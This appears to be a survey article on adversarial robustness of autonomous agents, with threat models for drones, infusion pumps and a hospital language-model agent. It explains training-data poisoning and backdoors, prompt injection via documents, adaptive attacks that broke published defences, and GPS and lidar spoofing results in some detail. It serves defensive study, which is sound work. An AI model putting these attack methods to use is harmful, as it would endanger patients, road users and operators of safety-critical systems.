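# Adversarial robustness of autonomous decision-making agents in safety-critical use

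## Why must machines that make dangerous decisions withstand deliberate manipulation?

An autonomous agent observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person deciding each one. Its use is safety-critical when a wrong action can cause death, injury or serious damage. Adversarial robustness is how well an agent keeps to its required behaviour when an attacker chooses its inputs or conditions to make it fail. The subject draws on safety engineering and computer security. It has become pressing because drones, vehicles and medical devices now use machine learning for some functions that engineers used to program by hand.

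All these agents run a loop. Many times a second, a drone reads its camera, motion sensors and satellite-navigation receiver, works out where it is, picks a heading and adjusts its rotor speeds. An automated insulin pump takes a glucose reading every few minutes, estimates where the wearer's blood sugar is heading and infuses a dose. A clinical software agent reads a patient's record, the latest laboratory results and perhaps an email from another hospital, then places an order or changes a prescription. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, divides the loop into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. The drone and the pump need only the first three. Each action changes what the agent observes next, so one false reading can affect many later steps.

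An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A policy can be a line of code, such as an instruction to stop delivering insulin when glucose falls below a limit. Increasingly, it is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of numbers that a training program adjusts little by little until the outputs are right. Nobody writes the resulting rule down, and it is hard to work out from the numbers.

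One way to train a policy is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of reward. In the standard notation that Qi and colleagues use, the agent in state s at time t takes action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The goal of training is to find the policy that maximises the expected value of the sum of γ^t · r(s, a) over all time steps, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected value is an average over the situations that come up in training. A situation that almost never comes up adds almost nothing to that average, so training does very little to make the policy handle it well.

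An attacker looks for these neglected situations or creates them. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can cause a network to classify it as a speed limit sign, even though a driver still reads it correctly.

### Accidents and opponents

Safety engineering usually deals with accidents, such as a worn bearing, a gust of wind or a nurse mistyping a dose, while security deals with people who look for faults and exploit them. The classic statement of this difference is Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). They wrote that most engineers program "Murphy's computer", where whatever can go wrong sometimes will, whereas a network under an opponent's control is "Satan's computer", which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

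Their evidence came from cryptographic protocols, which are exchanges of about two to five messages that computers use to identify one another. A flaw in one published protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to design, for seventeen, even though programs that short ought to be easy to get right. Normal use would not have exposed either flaw, since honest parties never send the messages that break the protocol.

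Anderson and Needham also describe a bank fraud that shows how little we can learn from an accident rate. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work while the mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A man with a card encoder discovered that he could put someone else's account number on his own card, enter his own PIN and withdraw the victim's money. He taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to move to fully online processing. The chance that random damage to a strip would produce another customer's valid account number is close to nil, so the cash machines would have passed a reliability test. In his 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, the security writer Bruce Schneier stressed that an adversary makes things fail in the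 worst way at the worst time, "again and again".

In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises makers of medical devices to assess safety risks and security risks separately because the two can't be estimated in the same way. A safety assessment can use records of past failures to estimate how often a part will fail. No such record predicts when someone will attack, so the security assessment considers exploitability, meaning how easily a person could use an existing weakness.

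### One wrong answer in a million

Suppose a controller gives a dangerous answer on one input in a million and makes 1,000 decisions a day. By chance, it will fail about once every 1,000 days, or a little under three years. Many operators would accept that rate, especially compared with that of a human driver or nurse.

Now suppose an attacker can try 1,000 inputs a second, drawn at random from the same range. At a failure rate of one in a million, finding an input that makes the controller fail takes a million tries on average, or about 17 minutes, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding one within 50 minutes. If the controller always responds to the same input in the same way, the attacker can then use that input to make it fail every time.

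An attacker can make a thousand tries a second only with a copy of the controller, or a good simulation of it, on their own computer. Against a live insulin pump that takes one reading every five minutes, the same blind search would take nine and a half years. Because the attacker's access makes such a large difference, security engineers record it in a formal threat model before they discuss defences.

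Guided search can find failures much faster than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a study from the AI company DeepMind, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. With random starting postures, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They then trained a second network to predict from the starting posture whether the agent would fall. The finished agent fell too rarely for the network to learn from, so they used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. The search drew a batch of starting postures, ran the agent only on the one the network rated most likely to cause a fall, and repeated. In the median case, it found a fall after 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure, the median dropped from about 1,000 episodes to 5.

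The researchers built this as a testing tool and used the agent's training records, which an outsider would often lack. But every posture and track came from the ordinary range of conditions, so nobody had to tamper with a sensor or invent a strange input. Uesato and colleagues also point out that an adversary with perfect knowledge would find the starting condition with the highest chance of failure and run it repeatedly.

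### What a clean test record proves

A manufacturer will reply that its controller has passed millions of tests without an error. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the failure rate could still be after such a record. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

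The approximation is good even for short series. At n = 20 it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley and urged fellow surgeons to use it, since some were reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. None of the published series he checked included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the absence of such injuries was still compatible with a true risk anywhere from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

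The rule requires a great deal of testing for dangerous machines. To show that the controller above errs on no more than one input in a million, its maker needs three million trials without an error, or more than eight years of one device's decisions. Showing a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about cars. If one at-fault crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, the maker must drive the car at least 100 million miles to find out whether it is worth selling.

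Even if the maker pays for all of these tests, the result gives no bound on failures under attack, because the rule applies only to inputs that arrive the way the test inputs did. Littlewood and Wright, who worked on software reliability at City University in London, describe operational testing as the generation of test cases with the same statistical properties as real use. Test results can predict performance in service because of this match, which an attacker breaks. Three million trials without a failure show that bad inputs make up at most about a millionth of the inputs received in normal use, but not that there are none. If there is one and the attacker has it, the controller fails every time the attacker uses it, even though the test report is still accurate. The trials are also no longer independent, since a competent attacker uses each failed attempt to choose the next.

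Reliability is an average over the inputs that come from the environment and ordinary users, while adversarial robustness depends on the worst input an attacker can cause, however rare that input would otherwise be.

### The luggage scanner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that machine learning systems should resist manipulation. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) treats this as one of the requirements that an algorithm takes on when it takes over work people used to do. Like the people it replaces, it should also be open to inspection and predictable to those it governs, and somebody should be answerable when it fails. Their example of manipulation involves a vision system that scans airline luggage for weapons. People will deliberately search such a system for flaws, and might find, say, a shape that stops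 the scanner from recognising a pistol next to it in a bag.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky observed that resistance to manipulation is an ordinary criterion in information security, "nearly *the* criterion", but that it seldom appeared in machine-learning journals, which focused more on how algorithms scaled up to larger computers. The remark about journals is now out of date, since attacks on learned models have become a research field. The argument for requiring such resistance holds up well, and it applies to any machine in a job where somebody gains from its mistakes, even if the machine is not very intelligent.

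An autonomous agent can be more vulnerable than a single scanner because it is copied across many machines. Ten thousand vehicles running the same model share every flaw in it. If each made 1,000 decisions a day with an error rate of one in a million, chance would produce about ten failures a day across the fleet, scattered over different places and times. An attacker with one working input can aim it at any of the vehicles, or at many of them in the same minute. Even highly skilled systems can have such flaws, as weak players showed when they beat superhuman Go programs. Conventional software in medical devices has already shown the same pattern. The FDA cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of vulnerabilities in widely used third-party components that raised safety concerns about devices across many clinical specialties.

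Agents also act on their decisions. If a baggage scanner misses a pistol, a guard may still open the bag, but a drone that computes a wrong heading immediately flies it. Qi and colleagues make a similar point about language models. An attack that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent with access to tools run unauthorised code or do something irreversible, often while no person is watching, because human oversight of agents tends to be intermittent. The FDA expects few security controls on a simple, unconnected thermometer, but considerably more when the same thermometer feeds a safety-critical control loop.

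### Would ordinary reliability engineering be enough?

A reliability engineer could object that this is a familiar problem. On this view, whatever an attacker exploits is a fault, so finding and removing the faults and adding backups would leave the attacker nothing to exploit.

Removing every fault would be enough, but an attacker can still search for any that remain. If the controller described earlier were improved a thousandfold, to one error in a billion, chance failures would occur only about once in 2,700 years. An attacker searching blindly would still find a fault in about 12 days, compared with 17 minutes before the improvement.

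Reliability engineers also rank faults by how often they cause harm, but an attacker can change that frequency. The FDA describes a software anomaly that a clinician encounters only sporadically in normal use, so the manufacturer reasonably judges the risk acceptable. An attacker may then work out how to trigger the anomaly continuously, and that judgement would no longer hold even though the software had not changed.

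Backup controllers add less protection than expected for a related reason. If three controllers each err on one input in a million, independently, all three err together on one input in 10^18. Three copies of one model compute the same function, so they all err on the same inputs. Having separate teams write separate versions is better, but Butler and Finelli found it problematic to assume that such versions fail independently, even when the faults are accidental. An attacker has reason to look for an input that makes every version fail.

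A more practical version of the objection is that attacks on pumps and drones are rare compared with accidents, so the money should go to preventing accidents. This is correct for some devices. The FDA notes that a device's design may give it a large software risk but only a small cybersecurity risk, or the reverse. But a low number of past attacks is weak evidence about the risk to a device that has just gained a network connection, or that someone has just found a reason to attack. Security work also cannot replace accident prevention. A login screen that keeps intruders out of an infusion pump may also delay a nurse in an emergency, and the FDA asks manufacturers to check that a control for one kind of risk does not create another.

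## Who might attack such a system, and how is the threat written down?

People attack the same kind of machine for different reasons. An army wants an enemy drone to miss its target, land or fly home. An extortion gang wants money from a hospital, and can get it by shutting down infusion pumps without changing a dose. A competitor may only want a copy of the software. A defence against one attacker may do nothing against another, so engineers first write a threat model, which states whom they are defending against.

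Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without stated limits on the attacker, the claim that a system is robust is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker who can do anything can overwrite the numbers inside the network. For machines that act over time, it helps to split capabilities into access (what the attacker can touch) and timing (when the attacker can touch it).

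### Goal, knowledge, access and timing

The standard vocabulary comes from AI 100-2, a document published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues name three goals for attacks on predictive systems. An integrity violation makes the system produce the wrong outputs that the attacker wants, which for an autonomous agent means wrong actions. An availability breakdown keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model.

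Attackers' goals overlap in practice. An attack that only slows the computer down can also cause a wrong action, because a drone that gets its heading half a second late flies the wrong course until the heading arrives. Stealing the controller may be only a first step, because the attacker can then search the copy for failures at a thousand tries a second.

Attackers of a learned policy can also differ in how specific a failure they want. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an attacker who wants the agent to collect as little reward as possible from one who wants to steer the environment into a particular state. For example, any crash or jam would satisfy someone who wants traffic chaos, but an assassin needs a specific car to crash. A test that reports only average reward can miss the targeted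 attack.

NIST sorts attackers' knowledge into three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to send it inputs and observe its outputs. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as a network's layout but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. Attackers can also learn more by taking apart a second-hand pump, or by training a stand-in model on public data and practising on it.

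Access to an autonomous agent comes through at least five routes:

- **Sensors.** The attacker changes the scene in front of a camera, or uses spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real.
- **Communications.** The attacker blocks, alters or imitates messages on a radio link or hospital network.
- **Training data.** The attacker slips altered examples into the material from which the policy learns.
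- **The software supply chain.** The attacker tampers with a library, a ready-made model or an update before it reaches the device.
- **The operator.** The attacker persuades a person to approve an action or ignore an alarm.

An attacker can target a system during training or once it is in operation. Poisoning means corrupting the training data. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that makes the system respond to a chosen trigger with behaviour the attacker has chosen, so the attacker usually has to act twice, first to plant the backdoor and later to present the trigger. An agent that keeps learning after release is also exposed to training attacks while it operates. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot can store the result of a successful attack as legitimate experience, which then reinforces the backdoor.

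### What NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS are for

NIST wrote AI 100-2 to give standards bodies and engineers a common language. It is voluntary and covers only attacks that exploit how machine learning works, leaving attacks on the surrounding computers and networks to ordinary cybersecurity. Someone who steals a technician's password and changes the settings on a patient's pump puts the patient in just as much danger, but that attack is outside the document's scope.

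The US non-profit research organisation MITRE keeps a catalogue of attack techniques that includes the use of stolen passwords. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups these techniques under 16 tactics, which are the goals an attacker pursues during an attack. They include reconnaissance, initial access, credential theft, preparing the attack on the model and, finally, impact. The tactic of gaining access to a model ranges from full knowledge of its internals to physical presence where it collects data, so a person standing beside a road with a painted sign has a form of access to the models in passing autonomous cars.

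ATLAS helps defenders plan tests and reconstruct incidents. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, a software agent that acts without continuous human oversight, it mapped the attacks onto ATLAS and looked for techniques that attackers rely on, since blocking one of them can cut off several routes of attack. The catalogue is changing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project with industry. Agents are attractive targets partly because, as MITRE notes, they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

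Both catalogues help an engineer notice threats, but working out how much damage a given attacker can do to a given policy requires a mathematical model.

### An attacker between the world and the agent

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has the states s, actions a, rewards r(s, a) and discount factor γ used in reinforcement learning, plus the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The policy π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it sees state s.

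*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models an attacker who changes what the agent observes. Its state-adversarial Markov decision process adds a set B(s) for every state s, containing everything the attacker can make the agent see when the true state is s. At each step, the attacker shows the agent some s′ from B(s), and the agent chooses its action as if s′ were the true state. The next state, however, depends on that action and s. If a drone is 30 metres up and the attacker can shift its altimeter reading by at most 5 metres, B(s) contains every reading from 25 to 35 metres.

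For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the worst possible attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over s′ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s′) · [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(next state) ],

where E is the expected value over next states. The action probabilities depend on the false state s′, while the rewards and the next state depend on the true state s. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding this worst attacker is itself an ordinary decision process, in which the attacker's "actions" are the false states and the attacker gains whatever the agent loses. An attacker can therefore learn to attack by trial and error, in the same way that the agent learned its task.

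An attacker can defeat an agent even when the set of allowed changes is very small. In the video game Pong, an ordinary agent won every game 21–0 without an attack, but lost every game 0–21 when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

### Attacks on actions, rewards, dynamics and the other player

Zhang's attacker changes only what the agent sees. Other threat models put the interference elsewhere in the loop, and they call for different defences.

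If the attacker alters actions, the policy chooses correctly, but the motor or pump receives a different command. Tampering with rewards usually happens during training and makes the agent learn the wrong behavior, which is why *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) compares it to data poisoning. An attack on the dynamics changes how the environment responds, so the agent sees the true state, but its vehicle is heavier or the road is slicker than in training. In the robust Markov decision process, an older formalism, an opponent picks the worst transition probabilities from an allowed set.

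An attacker can also be another agent in the same environment, such as a driver who cuts in front of an autonomous car to make it brake. Both the driver and the car see the true state, and the driver changes it by acting in the world. Comparing camera and radar data may expose a false obstacle, but it doesn't prevent this attack because the driver's car is really there.

In all of these models, errors can build up from step to step. A one-degree heading error puts a drone about 175 metres off course after 10 kilometres.

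### The price of robustness in a world with two states

The smallest useful example has two equally likely states, left and right. The agent earns 1 for the action that matches the true state and 0 for the other. The attacker can show the agent either state at any time.

An agent that relies on its observation earns 1 when nobody attacks and 0 when the attacker swaps the observations. An agent that ignores the observation and flips a coin earns 0.5 on average in both cases. The second agent is perfectly robust in the sense that the attacker can't lower its average reward, but without an attack it earns only half as much as the first.

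No policy can avoid this trade-off. Let a be the probability that the agent goes left when it sees left, and b the probability that it goes right when it sees right. Without an attack, its expected reward is (a + b)/2. With the observations swapped, it is ((1 − b) + (1 − a))/2, which equals 1 − (a + b)/2. The two rewards add up to 1, so raising the reward under attack lowers the reward without an attack by the same amount, and no policy can guarantee more than 0.5.

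Whether an agent should trust its observations or flip a coin depends partly on how often attacks happen. If the attacker swaps observations on a fraction f of occasions, trusting them earns 1 − f on average, which beats the coin as long as f is below one half. A larger penalty for errors doesn't change this threshold, because the coin-flipper is wrong half the time anyway. The threshold can be much lower if the agent has a safe third option, such as stopping. For example, if a wrong action scores −100 and stopping scores 0, trusting earns (1 − f) − 100f, so stopping is better once f exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. The attacker chooses f, so a designer can't treat it as a fixed accident rate.

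Shrinking B(s) is often better. The two-state world is so harsh because the attacker controls everything the agent knows. If the agent has a second sensor that also tells left from right and that the attacker can't reach, the attacker can no longer pass one state off as the other, and the agent can earn 1 without giving anything up.

Zhang and colleagues give a multi-step example with three states. Each step earns at most 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the best possible total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The best ordinary policy earns 100 from any starting state without an attacker, but nothing under attack. Choosing actions at random earns 50 either way. The attacker also can't affect a policy that always takes the first action, whatever it sees, and this policy earns 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best from every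 starting state, but under attack this example has none, so the designer has to decide which starting states matter most.

They also proved that an attack can lower the value of any state by at most α · D, where D measures how far the attacker can shift the policy's action probabilities and α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. This result motivates training methods that keep D small, but it is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, although the agent can never lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

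### Why the attacker must know the defence

A threat model must also specify whether the attacker knows the defence. Security engineers assume the attacker does, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle after the cryptographer who published it in 1883. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A secret pattern built into ten thousand identical pumps would probably meet neither condition, since replacing it would require a recall and anyone can buy a pump to study.

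An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified, with the attacker restricted only by the threat model. Gradient masking shows why this knowledge matters. Many attacks follow the network's gradient, which indicates the small change of input that increases the error fastest. Some defences mask the gradient by scrambling it, so attacks that depend on it fail. But the inputs that fool the network still exist, and an attacker who knows about the masking can find them by sending queries and observing the outputs.

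Whether a policy appears robust can depend on which attack is used to test it. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot that scored about 4,620 points when undisturbed. It still scored 4,589 under an attack from earlier research, so a tester who used only that attack would have called it robust. One of the team's own attacks, with the same limits on what it could change, reduced the score to 914.

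Testers should also combine the results of their attacks for each input. If one attack succeeds on half of the inputs and another succeeds on the other half, reporting them separately gives a failure rate of 50% for each. A real attacker would use whichever attack works on each input and succeed every time.

Published defences have often failed against attacks designed specifically for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors had tried to test them against such adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near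 zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Nasr and colleagues gave themselves ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. A device maker may reasonably care about that effort, since an attacker who can experiment only on a live insulin pump learns more slowly than one who owns a copy. However, a defence that withstands an attacker with limited knowledge may still fail against a fully informed one. Testing against full knowledge covers both cases because, as *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out, an attacker who can compute gradients is free to ignore them.

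### Do small perturbations miss what real attackers do?

Most research on adversarial examples defines B(s) as a small ball around the true state, in which no pixel or sensor value moves by more than some ε. Critics say real attackers don't work this way. A spoofer can move a drone's apparent position by kilometres, and a thief with a stolen password doesn't need to alter any input. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems, and that attackers have other methods.

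Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from network intrusion detection, where criminals have a strong motive to fool the software. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who noted that there was no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade such systems. Changes that require no knowledge of the model are easier to make. Attackers also can't adjust the detector's inputs freely, because the inputs describe real network traffic and depend on one another.

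Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-ball model is "highly limited". They defend it as a precise exercise whose results others can check, and argue that a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Their argument is plausible for a camera, since an attacker who can change a whole scene can usually also produce many small changes. It is less convincing for intrusion detection, where some of the tiny changes the model allows may not correspond to any traffic that anyone could send.

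Even where the argument holds, it supports using a small-ball test to reject a policy but gives little reason to approve one that passes. Such a policy may still fail when the attacker changes what the picture means. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that uses an image generator to make changes of this kind, beyond the usual size limits, and reports large losses of reward in several environments.

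Zhang's formalism avoids most of this criticism because B(s) can be any set. For a spoofed receiver, it can contain every position that the false signal could make the receiver report. Choosing the set takes engineering judgement. If it is too small, the analysis misses real attacks, and if it includes everything, the problem reduces to the two-state example, where no policy does better than a coin toss. A narrower limit is that Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who responds only to the present state and never changes method, so their analysis does not cover a spoofer who drags a drone off course a metre at a time.

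The threat models below illustrate three typical systems. The last column covers a language-model agent whose sensor input is a stream of text. The main danger there is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads so that it obeys the attacker.

| | Surveillance drone | Networked infusion pump | Hospital software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely attacker** | An opposing force with radio equipment | An extortion gang, or someone with a grudge and access to the ward | A fraudster or vandal who can send the hospital a document |
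| **Goal** | Push the drone off course, blind it or capture it | Stop many pumps at once, or change one patient's dose | Alter an order, leak records or block the agent's work |
| **Knowledge** | Grey-box: knows the commercial parts, and may have a captured drone | Close to white-box: can buy the same model and take it apart | Black-box at first, but can practise on the same commercial language model |
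| **Access** | Satellite-navigation signals, the command link, the scene below | The hospital network, software updates, wireless readings, the nurse | Emails, referral letters, web pages, stored notes, the clinician who approves orders |
| **Timing** | Mostly in operation; earlier through a supplier | In operation, or through a corrupted update | In operation; a false note in memory can take effect weeks later |
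| **What the agent can be shown, B(s)** | Any position the false signal can suggest, and any scene the opponent can stage | Any reading the wireless sensor could plausibly send | Any text in a document that an outsider can write |
| **Assumed out of reach** | Encryption keys and flight software, until capture | A dose limit built into separate hardware | The ordering system's own rules and the hospital's login system |

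## How are sensors and machine perception deceived, and what protects them?

A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the arrival time of a radio wave or the brightness of a patch of road, and software turns the measurement into an estimate of where the machine is or what surrounds it. Anyone who can produce that quantity can give the software a false measurement without breaking into the computer. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace false measurements through localisation, object detection, tracking, prediction, planning and control. They stress that fooling one component does not guarantee harm, because the error must survive every later step to change how the vehicle moves.

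### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. The civil signals of GPS, the American system, are unencrypted and carry no proof of their origin, according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*. A nearby transmitter can imitate these signals and drown out the real ones.

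On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team spoofed the GPS signals received by a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test. The drone, an unmodified Hornet Mini about 1.5 metres long and similar to those that police forces flew, hovered on autopilot about 18 metres above the ground while the team transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. At first the false signals matched the real ones to within a few metres, so the receiver switched to them without a visible jump. The team then altered them so that the receiver showed the drone climbing. The autopilot corrected by descending, and the drone dropped towards the ground while a safety pilot stood by. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this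 the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone can take over a drone by GPS spoofing. Iran had claimed six months earlier to have captured a CIA drone by spoofing, but Shepard and colleagues considered the claim highly questionable.

The Hornet Mini's altimeter might have prevented the descent, because the aircraft took its height from the altimeter and ignored the height from GPS. But it combined its sensors in a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts the next state from the current motion and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. The prediction used the vertical velocity from GPS.

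A simplified filter shows how a false velocity gets past a working altimeter. At each update, the filter adds v · Δt to its last height estimate, where v is the GPS velocity and Δt is the time between updates. It then moves the result a fraction K of the way towards the altimeter reading. If the attacker holds v at a constant false value and the autopilot keeps the estimate at the commanded height h₀, the true height settles at

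h₀ − v · Δt · (1 − K)/K.

With one update a second, a false climb of 2 metres a second and K = 0.1, the drone ends up 18 metres too low, which puts it on the ground. With K = 0.5 it is only 2 metres too low, but it also reacts more to the altimeter's ordinary noise.

Crashing a drone this way is much easier than steering it. To steer it, the attacker must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how the autopilot will respond. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a spoofer like theirs with a year's work, and that a cheap commercial signal simulator could disrupt a drone's navigation.

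This interference has become common at sea. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, analysed the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for areas where many ships appeared to make impossible movements at once, such as travelling faster than 60 knots, crossing land or jumping more than 5 kilometres from their predicted position. They found 31 areas where this persisted, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. Some are close to wars, where armies also jam satellite signals, but others are in the Gulf of Mexico and around the Canary Islands. In May 2025, the 75,000-ton container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after a spoofing incident and stayed there for more than five weeks. It ran aground in one of the 31 areas, which had already been active in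 January.

The figures for aircraft are harder to interpret because they measure different things and so don't show a trend. The UN's aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. Better records may come from the aircraft themselves. *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that logs the symptoms of interference and where each aircraft was at the time. On the ground, US government auditors found that the Federal Aviation Administration lacks continuous monitoring for jamming that affects aviation communications, as Ryan (2026) reports in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*. Most of these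 ships and aircraft have crews who can notice a wrong position, but an autonomous vehicle needs software to do that.

### Lidar

A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses in many directions and timing their reflections. The receiver also accepts pulses from another laser, because they arrive through the same physical channel, as Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. An attacker can add points to the lidar's data that look like an obstacle, so that the car brakes, or remove the points from a real obstacle, so that the car keeps driving.

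Adding a few false points to a lidar's data is not enough to stop a car. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) fed recorded spoofing data into Baidu's Apollo driving software at various angles and in various shapes, but the software never registered an obstacle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that making a false car appear within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. They consider a moving false car at medium range more feasible, because the prediction software may extend its path into a collision course, which makes the planner brake hard.

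In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues spoofed a lidar moving at 60 km/h, while the fastest target in earlier physical tests had moved at 5 km/h. They built a roadside device that finds an approaching lidar with an infrared camera and keeps a laser pointed at it. On a private road, they drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres beside the lane. They made four runs at each of six speeds and started the attack from about 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Without the attack, it found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres. A car at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake and travels another 17 during one second of reaction time, so a car that first detected the pedestrian at 20 metres could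 not stop in time.

The attack worked less well against a newer lidar that checks its pulses for a "fingerprint", a pattern in their timing. At 60 km/h, the attack always worked beyond 40 metres, but its success rate fell to 50% between 20 and 30 metres. At that range the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so the attack made little difference.

A person drove the car in these tests, so the team also tested a vehicle with an older lidar that was controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving program. Normally the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car. When the team projected a ghost wall instead, the vehicle stopped until the attack ended. The crash happened at no more than 5 km/h and the stop at no more than 15 km/h. The team showed deception at road speed and a wrong action by driving software,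 but not both in the same experiment. The device also needs a straight, flat road and advance knowledge of the lidar's height. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures.

Some vehicles also estimate their position by matching lidar points against a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports road experiments in which laser spoofing shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane. A vehicle that steers to correct this apparent error can drive off the road.

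Newer lidars fingerprint their pulses and vary their timing. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, not to stop attackers. Sato and colleagues explain that stronger fingerprints would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. An attacker can also avoid the fingerprint check with mirrors, which return the lidar's own pulses from a misleading direction. *MirrorDrift* (2026) describes moving mirrors that caused position errors of up to 6.03 metres in an automotive lidar with built-in interference protection.

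### Cameras and printed patterns

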